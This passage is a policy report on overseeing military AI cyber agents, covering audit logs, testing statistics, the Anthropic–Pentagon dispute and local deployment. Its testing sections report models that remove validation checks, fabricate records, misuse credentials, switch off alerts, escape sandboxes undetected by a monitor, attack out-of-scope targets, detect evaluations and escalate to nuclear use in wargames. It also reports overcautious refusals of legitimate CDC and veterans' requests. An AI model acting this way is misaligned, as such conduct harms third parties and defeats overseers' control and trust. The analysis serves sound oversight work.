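| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files about collection under FISA | It has no role in cyber attacks |
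| Ordinary courts | Evidence in a particular case | The government can invoke the state secrets privilege |
| Committees of Congress | Briefings, and records they ask for | They have small staffs and may not know what to request |

Ordinary courts are probably the weakest of these readers. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. Only the agencies had the records that might have answered that question. Someone an AI system wrongly flags is in much the same position, because they can't use a log they don't know exists.

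Congress's intelligence committees have more power, since they have a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" and can demand documents, but they have less time. The agent in the storage example generates about two billion words of logs a day, much of it repeated, and a committee can't find a problem in them without knowing where to look.

### Records without an independent reader

EPIC's complaint that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights could also apply to a log that only its owner reads. An agency that designs the system, keeps the records and decides who may see them is reviewing its own conduct, and it can record its mistakes accurately without correcting them. The independence of internal watchdogs isn't secure, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

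Commanders need the records for their own purposes when an agent's mistakes hurt the mission. A unit whose agent keeps disconnecting the wrong computers wants to know why, whether or not an outsider is watching. This argument is much less convincing when the mistake harms somebody else, such as a foreign clinic or an American whose messages turn up in a summary.

Records can let independent reviewers find misuse later, as they did with the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. The bureau logged its searches, and Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples and reported violations to the surveillance court. A court opinion published in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, including some about people arrested at protests and donors to a congressional campaign. By then the FBI had changed its software so that agents had to choose to search this data, and it required a lawyer's approval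 for large batches of searches. Its searches about US persons fell from about 3 million in one year to about 120,000 in the next, partly because a single hacking investigation had accounted for some 1.9 million of the earlier searches.

The reply doesn't defeat the objection, because the FBI's logs led to change only after people outside the bureau had the right to read them. No court reviews what a military cyber agent does on a foreign server, so an inspector general or a congressional committee would have to read the logs, which could go unread for years.

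An independent inspector can check the log by reading only some of its entries. If 300 entries picked at random contain no faults, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are faulty. But a random sample will usually miss a single disastrous action among tens of thousands of harmless ones, so the inspector should also read every entry in which a person overrode a rule or the agent interacted with a computer outside the military's own networks. The inspector also needs to hold the latest fingerprint, so that the agency can't rewrite the log undetected before the visit.

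## Testing whether the rules hold

Testing is supposed to find an agent's mistakes before it reaches a live network, whereas an inspector who samples its logs finds them only afterwards. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 demands "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" from the national security agencies but doesn't define the terms. Engineers usually take testing to mean running the system and recording what happens, evaluation to mean judging whether the results are good enough, verification to mean checking that the system meets its specification, and validation to mean checking that the specification suits the job. An agent that isolates only listed laptops, as specified, would pass verification. It would still fail validation if intruders carried on, or if the list included the laptop that runs a clinic's appointments.

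### From the sandbox to the live network

The full test sequence for a classified cyber agent isn't public, but it probably resembles the tests the military runs on other software, with some additions for AI.

Testers first run functional tests in a sandbox, giving the agent cases with known right answers, such as a laptop that isn't on the asset list or an order that expired an hour ago. If a policy check sits between the model and the network, they should also test it by sending it forbidden requests directly. The check is ordinary software, so they can cover nearly every combination of inputs. They can't do that for the model, because a slight change in wording may lead to a different action.

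In adversarial tests, a red team attacks the system, for example by hiding instructions in a file the agent will read, stealing a low-level account, or looking for a route to the network that avoids the check. Some of this work is now automated. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes auditing agents to which OpenAI gives large amounts of computing power. These agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that stood in the way, and fabricating records without telling the user. But such audits don't reveal how often the faults occur in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out. A red team's success rate doesn't measure this either, because the team looks for the worst case.

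The next tests involve operators. The command can plant bad requests among the real ones on a normal shift and count how many the reviewers catch. This would replace a guess, like the 70% in the earlier example, with a measurement. Testers should also have an operator stop the agent halfway through changing passwords, then time how long the staff take to restore communication between the servers.

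A senior official then decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate. The official reads the test results and security plan, accepts the remaining risk in writing, and can attach conditions and an end date. The authorisation applies to a system in a particular setting, so an agent approved for an unclassified network isn't automatically approved for a secret one. The decision is mainly about cybersecurity rather than the quality of the agent's advice.

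Monitoring continues while the agent runs. Staff compare its refusals, forbidden requests and reversed actions with the test results, and withdraw the agent if the figures differ too much. Many organisations also use a second AI model to watch the first, but this method is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed complicated steps.

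### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and rules tested. In simulated cyber tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on third parties outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour became much rarer when the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Instructions can also cause harm. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought this included monitoring notifications.

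No public American text lists what should trigger a retest for a cyber agent. A reasonable list would look like this:

| Change | What may go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | The model refuses different requests, or misuses a tool it used to handle well | Everything, including tests with operators |
| Standing instructions | A new sentence changes how the model applies an old one | Functional and adversarial tests |
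| New tool or wider permission | The agent can reach something nobody tested | Adversarial tests and a new authorisation |
| New order or coded rule | It conflicts with an order already in force | Functional tests of the policy check |
| Classifier threshold | More misses or more false alarms | The classifier's own test set, and a sample of full tasks |
| Network layout | The asset list no longer matches the machines | Comparison of the records with the real network |
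| Incident or newly published attack | The same trick works here | That attack, with variations |

Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models makes the first row the most difficult to carry out. Computers can run thousands of automated trials in that time, but tests with operators need real shifts and people who are busy defending the network. A command could keep the old version running until the new one passes, although the pressure to show quick adoption makes this harder.

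### What 300 clean trials prove

Say an agent completes 300 trials without breaking a rule. If *p* is its true rate of violations and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. Statisticians look for the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05    so p = 0.0099, or about 1%
Shortcut: 3 ÷ number of trials = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%
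2,000 actions a day × 1% = up to 20 violations a day
```

The shortcut is called the rule of three. It gives an upper limit at 95% confidence, not an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower or zero. But the test can't rule out 20 violations a day. The command would need about 6,000 clean trials to show that the agent averages fewer than one violation a day, and about 180,000 to show fewer than one a month. A single violation in the original 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 31 a day.

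The command also has to decide which violations to count. In a simple tally, reading a log without permission and deleting a hospital's database would each be one violation, so testers need a separate, much larger set of trials for irreversible actions.

### Why the real limit is usually higher

Test writers are more likely to write 30 situations and make ten versions of each, changing names, times and wording, than to invent 300 unrelated situations. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine too, so those nine add less evidence than nine new situations would. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9*r*, where *r* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

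| Agreement within each group of ten | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 110 |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 200 |

The limits in the table are approximate, but they show that the same 300 clean trials can support very different conclusions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues faced this problem in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for which they turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. They used the scenario as the unit of statistical analysis because answers within a scenario are correlated.

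Testers need to try many different situations and run each one several times. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, so a tester who asks once may see a safe answer that the model would not repeat.

Making the test cases representative is harder. The 1% limit holds only if future requests come from the same mix as the test cases, and an attacker has good reason to change that mix. An attacker who finds one file that hijacks the agent will send it repeatedly, so the agent's overall failure rate in tests is a poor guide to its failure rate during an attack.

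### Models that notice the test

Models can often tell a test from real work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Using other developers' models wouldn't avoid the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested.

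The 96% figure measures how often the thought of being tested came up, not its effect on the model's behaviour. A model might suspect a test and act no differently. Anthropic has looked for an effect inside the model, and its audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

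In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, both in a safety test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. This is the opposite of the fear that models behave well only when they think somebody is watching.

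The models seem to have misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions. The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

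Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction. A military agent that finds a note reading "do not disconnect this server" might obey it on a real network but dismiss it in a sandbox as bait. A more realistic sandbox should help, although OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. A working copy of an Army network, with real tools, would contain fewer of these clues.

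Testers must still decide how to interpret a bad result when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. This question came up after AISI tested Mythos 5 with live internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence regardless of such reasoning. In their simulated replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

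Good test results deserve less trust than violations, since a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of the test. A command can't settle that dispute before it deploys an agent, but it can count violations in full and discount clean runs. This underrates some models but errs on the side of caution.

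### Language models as commanders in simulated crises

A model's behaviour can change with the situation, and simulated wars are an extreme case. They matter to the Pentagon because it wants AI agents to help plan campaigns, where a model's recommendation could influence how far a crisis escalates.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

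GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It would have looked cautious if tested only in open-ended crises, so Payne recommends varying the time pressure in safety tests.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for a single decision instead of having them play a whole game. In their 76 escalation scenarios, each model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when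 advising the United States. For about a quarter of the prompts, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The two studies look contradictory partly because they count different things. Payne counts a game if the model reaches the tactical level even once, and an average game lasted about 16 turns. A 2% chance per turn would add up to 28% over 16 turns. Payne's tactical level also includes everything above it on the scale, so even a threat of a strategic strike seems to count. The rest of the gap probably comes from playing against an opponent that escalates too.

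Neither study forecasts what would happen in a real crisis. Payne ran only 21 games, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, which is how both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened. Jensen and colleagues offered no option to negotiate or ask for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All the models in both studies are now old, and no government is known to let a model decide on nuclear use.

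Jensen and colleagues argue that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain version and needs its own evaluation. A planning staff that buys a model because it looked restrained in a published study would be relying on a test of a different system.

### Who does the testing now

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023. NSM-25 required the centre to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyber attacks, but that order is no longer in force. The task NSPM-11 gives the centre is to help build partnerships with "willing" companies to protect American AI from theft and attack, which may include joint red-team exercises. Companies can decline, and testing whether a spy could steal a model doesn't show whether Army Cyber Command's AI agents stay within their orders.

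The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered bear more directly on that question. The defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit them by October. The methods must include "conformity verification" and upkeep for high-security systems. Conformity verification presumably means checking that the installed system still matches the approved one. There is no public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods cover an agent's behaviour or only its security.

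The planned national security test range could provide the realistic network that a convincing test needs. The range depends on funding from Congress, and there is no public sign yet that it exists.

The Pentagon already has a test office with some independence. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The director reports to the defense secretary, not to the people who run the programmes, and sends Congress a yearly report. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the department. The office concentrates on major programmes, though the director can add others. It could easily miss a small team's agent, like those from Task Force Lexington, and having half the staff will make it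 harder to look for such agents.

### In-house or independent

Cyber agencies have good reasons to test their own systems. Their staff have the clearances, know the missions, can use real intrusion data and can start on the day a model arrives. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, accepts this approach but argues in Nguyen and Horowitz that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, so he also calls for independent evaluation.

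The main argument against relying on in-house tests is that teams have an incentive to avoid failing them. Hegseth's rules reward speed, and a failed test causes delay. Even without falsifying results, a team under pressure can choose easy scenarios, count ten versions of one case as ten trials, or ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive the test.

Britain separates the roles more clearly. AISI belongs to a civilian department and tests leading models before and after release, while defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre work closely with it, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But AISI's published work covers models, not the finished systems that a British cyber unit runs. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 also showed that an independent tester isn't necessarily competent.

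Secrecy need not prevent independent testing, because independence depends on who can suppress the results. A cleared team with its own budget and a duty to report to Congress could test a classified agent without revealing anything to the public. It could also keep some test cases from the developers. Developers who know every case will fix the agent's failures on those cases, and the agent can then pass all 300 trials without becoming any safer in situations the trials don't cover.

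## Whether the vendor or the government sets the limits

The company that built an AI model can forbid the military from using it for a task, even if the system passes every test. The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over this for most of 2026, and their dispute mixes two questions: who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought (permission), and who can change the model, block its answers or switch it off (control).

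Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses of Claude, but the company couldn't enforce this ban by technical means, see how the Pentagon used the model or access a copy that was already running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, treats these facts as undisputed. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company's main control was through training the model, which influenced what it would refuse.

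### Three vendors' terms

The public evidence about contracts is uneven. Anthropic's terms appear in the court record, and the company published part of its position. OpenAI released contract extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms come from press reports. In *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Axios confirmed the main term with one unnamed source and took the detail about safety settings from another news outlet, The Information.

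| Term | Anthropic (January 2026) | OpenAI (March 2026) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Court record: includes foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations | Published contract text: "all lawful purposes" | Press report: "all lawful use" |
| Exclusions | Court record: mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Published contract text: intentional domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes decisions where the rules require a human | Press report: same aims as OpenAI, but critics say the wording isn't binding |
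| Safety settings | Court record: Anthropic trains the model but can't intervene later | Published company statement: OpenAI has full discretion | Press report: Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Hosting | Court record: platforms run by partners | Published company statement: cloud only | Press report: classified settings, no details |
| Vendor staff | Court record: they respond to the department's feedback and requests | Published company statement: cleared engineers and safety researchers take part | Not reported |
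| Remedy for breach | Not public | Published company statement: OpenAI can end the contract | Not reported |

Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, so neither of its exclusions would have stopped Cyber Command from using Claude to break into a foreign server. The surveillance exclusion matters more to the NSA, whose collection can include Americans' messages.

Google told Axios that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" under the agreement. If the reports are right, Google has given up both the right to decide which uses are allowed and control over how its AI is used.

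An "any lawful use" standard depends on who decides what is lawful, and the department's own lawyers decide first. A vendor that would disagree may never learn about the use, especially on a classified network, and a court may never hear the dispute.

### What OpenAI's clauses allow

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. The contract allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons or making other high-stakes decisions only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

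The department writes its own policy, so it sets much of the limit itself. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop and exempts cyber operations. On its own, the weapons clause would rule out very little of what a cyber command does.

OpenAI relies more on running the model only in the cloud. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a drone with a working connection or for a cyber weapon, which may need only a network.

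The company also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen its limits. The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 with the date of the 2023 version, which suggests a revised directive would not automatically replace it. But the phrase "Department policy" has no date. The contract also names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, presumably as amended, because Congress has changed it substantially. Government lawyers could argue that "applicable law" means the law on the day somebody uses the model. Unpublished clauses may settle the point. If they don't, the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could be the first test.

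The surveillance wording improved within days. The original text banned "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. It also didn't mention data that the government buys. Anthropic's chief executive had just pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

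OpenAI's 2 March addition to its contract bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also records the department's understanding that the ban covers tracking people with commercially acquired personal data. The contract therefore seems stricter on purchased data than the law as Amodei describes it.

The ban still has two weaknesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out an American whose messages appear in a summary of foreign intercepts, because nobody set out to monitor that person. The ban also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as forbidding only what is already illegal. That reading fits poorly with the sentence on purchased data, which would then add almost nothing.

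OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language it quotes does not include this promise. The exclusion may be hard to apply because the NSA and Cyber Command share a leader and a task force on frontier models. If an NSA engineer installs and tests an OpenAI model for Cyber Command, it is debatable which organisation is using it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's May agreement for the most highly classified networks keeps the exclusion.

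### The rule against disabling a system

Under NSPM-11, no company may disable or materially change a system that agencies depend on unless the government approves. That rule alone would still let a vendor forbid some lawful uses by contract, but Hegseth's January strategy demands "any lawful use" terms, which would remove that power too.

Anthropic could easily comply with the rule because it can't reach a deployed copy of Claude Gov. Google's reported terms also fit it well. OpenAI would have the most difficulty because it runs and updates the classifiers around its model. An update could block requests the system previously answered, which looks like a material change. Ending the contract would also switch off the model, which runs in OpenAI's cloud. The company's "full discretion" over safety is therefore hard to reconcile with the memorandum, unless the government approves some changes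 in advance.

Advance approval would be sensible for some changes. The command should test an update that makes the model refuse a whole type of military task before it takes effect. But if hackers discover a phrase that makes an agent ignore its orders, the vendor should be able to block it the same day without waiting for a committee. A contract could separate these two kinds of change, and could require the vendor to keep the old version running for a set period if either side ends the agreement. It is unclear how agencies are putting the rule into contracts.

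The rule would not have prevented parts of the NSA from losing Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic switched the model off in response to the government's own order. It also doesn't oblige a company to sell its next model, so an agency could keep a system that nobody may disable and still fall behind. And it doesn't cover refusals that the vendor trained into the model before delivery, and those refusals became the central issue in court.

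### The government's case

A democratic government should decide how its armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a technology executive. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument and adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. A command that uses models from three companies might also have to follow three sets of private rules during one operation.

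Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is accurate, even that requirement would be unworkable during an attack that lasts a few minutes.

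The military also needs to know that a system will work in war. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a federal appeals court on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Some evidence supports this concern. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Claude 4.5 Opus also refused many of the veterans' questions in tests by FitzGerald and colleagues. Neither case involved Claude Gov, but a commander would want proof that it behaves differently.

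These are good reasons to avoid a supplier whose terms don't suit the mission, but much weaker reasons to punish it. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop doing business with a company it didn't trust. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

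### The vendors' case

A developer knows a great deal about how its model fails, and it has good reason to warn the customer if it can't guarantee that the model will identify the right target. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but thinks today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to run them. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but Amodei says the department did not accept. The later incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies during tests support this caution.

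The vendors' second argument is that the law has gaps. Purchased records may each reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life and do this for millions of people. A promise to obey the law gives little protection if legislators never considered that use. The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's wording on purchased data helps the vendors' case, because it shows that the Pentagon can evidently accept at least one limit that appears to go beyond the law.

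Vendors also feel responsible for what they sell. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk. Manufacturers in other industries often state what their products aren't fit for, and few people regard this as an attempt to run the customer's business.

The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is largely about reliability, so the two sides could test the models' reliability and revise the limit as they improve. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly. That objection is a political judgement, and a company has no special authority to make it for the country, though it can decline to sell.

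One company's refusal also protects the public only if its competitors refuse too. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic.

### Leaving the decision to Congress

A law could set the same limits for every vendor and for the government. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* calls for legislation against unconstitutional uses of AI, arguing that a private company has been doing legislators' work. Legislation would answer the government's objection about democratic authority, since elected representatives would make the rules. It would also help with the vendors' complaint about outdated law, since Congress could, for instance, forbid agencies to track Americans with purchased data, whichever model they use.

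Campaigners have more specific proposals. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute wants more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that an operator has some time to think. That is a very low minimum, shorter than the time participants had in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment.

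Congress is slow, however, and its current defence bill relies on the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A statute about permitted uses would also leave open who controls the system. Lawmakers could ban mass surveillance without deciding whether a vendor may update a classifier during a war, so contracts would still have to cover that.

### From the blacklisting to the August ruling

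In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude went on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on surveillance and one on weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

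When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went before two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
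| What they might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

Negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a blog post by thezvi, includes an excerpt showing that he asked for one change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The difference could matter where the law doesn't address a practice, as may be the case with new kinds of AI surveillance. "Only as permitted" suggests that the department needs positive permission, while "in accordance with" suggests that it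 may do anything the law doesn't forbid.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the Section 3252 designation and both public orders while the case continued. AP (2026) reports that Lin rejected the idea that an American company could be branded a saboteur for disagreeing with the government, calling it "Orwellian". The Pentagon could still switch to another supplier under the injunction. The government appealed a week later.

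On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why this didn't contradict Lin. The judges were considering a different law and did not decide whether the designation was legal. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran. Contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude for defence work.

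The government then changed its argument. Michael had warned in his original memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After the company showed that it lacked the access to do so, government lawyers said their "true concern" was that it might secretly train limits into a future version, which the department's tests could miss. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's reply that the designation was "in search of a justification".

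Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on most points. Hegseth had announced the designation before his staff wrote the four-page memorandum meant to justify it, in which they said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and misapplied a law about hostile saboteurs to an open disagreement. The continued negotiations made the fear of sabotage harder to believe. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

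### The September ruling and what remains undecided

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Section 4713 depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, even with good intentions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the judges accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

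Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The majority's reading is so broad that, as the National Law Review points out, it could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. It could also cover OpenAI, whose classifiers can change what a running system does, whereas Anthropic could influence Claude Gov only before delivery. Under this reading, whether a vendor is safe depends less on its technical arrangements than on whether the secretary objects to them.

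For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out Trump's order. Cyber Command and the NSA are part of the Pentagon, so the designation still in force applies to their systems.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most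 because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In California, Lin's permanent injunction remains the latest known ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal, but The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in California by October. The government's earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold in August while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

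The courts disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it was responding to a refused contract term. A company that wants to criticise the Pentagon during negotiations can't safely rely on either finding until a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit resolves the conflict.

Neither court decided whether the uses that Anthropic refused would be lawful, how to interpret OpenAI's or Google's terms, or how far NSPM-11 can restrict a vendor's control of its own safety software. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was not at issue in either case, so whether the government could force a company to supply a model without its usual limits is still unsettled.

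## Risks of running AI inside one closed network

A locally bounded deployment confines an AI system to one enclave, site or command, with its own model copy, settings and logs. This gives the government much of the control that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to keep. But the people on that network may be the only ones who can notice a fault or misuse.

### Four forms of local deployment

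Local deployments differ mainly in who runs the computers.

| Form | Who can see its use | Who can update it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run classified cloud | The agency, and cleared vendor staff as far as the contract allows | The vendor, with the government's approval | The agency; also the vendor, though policy forbids it to act alone |
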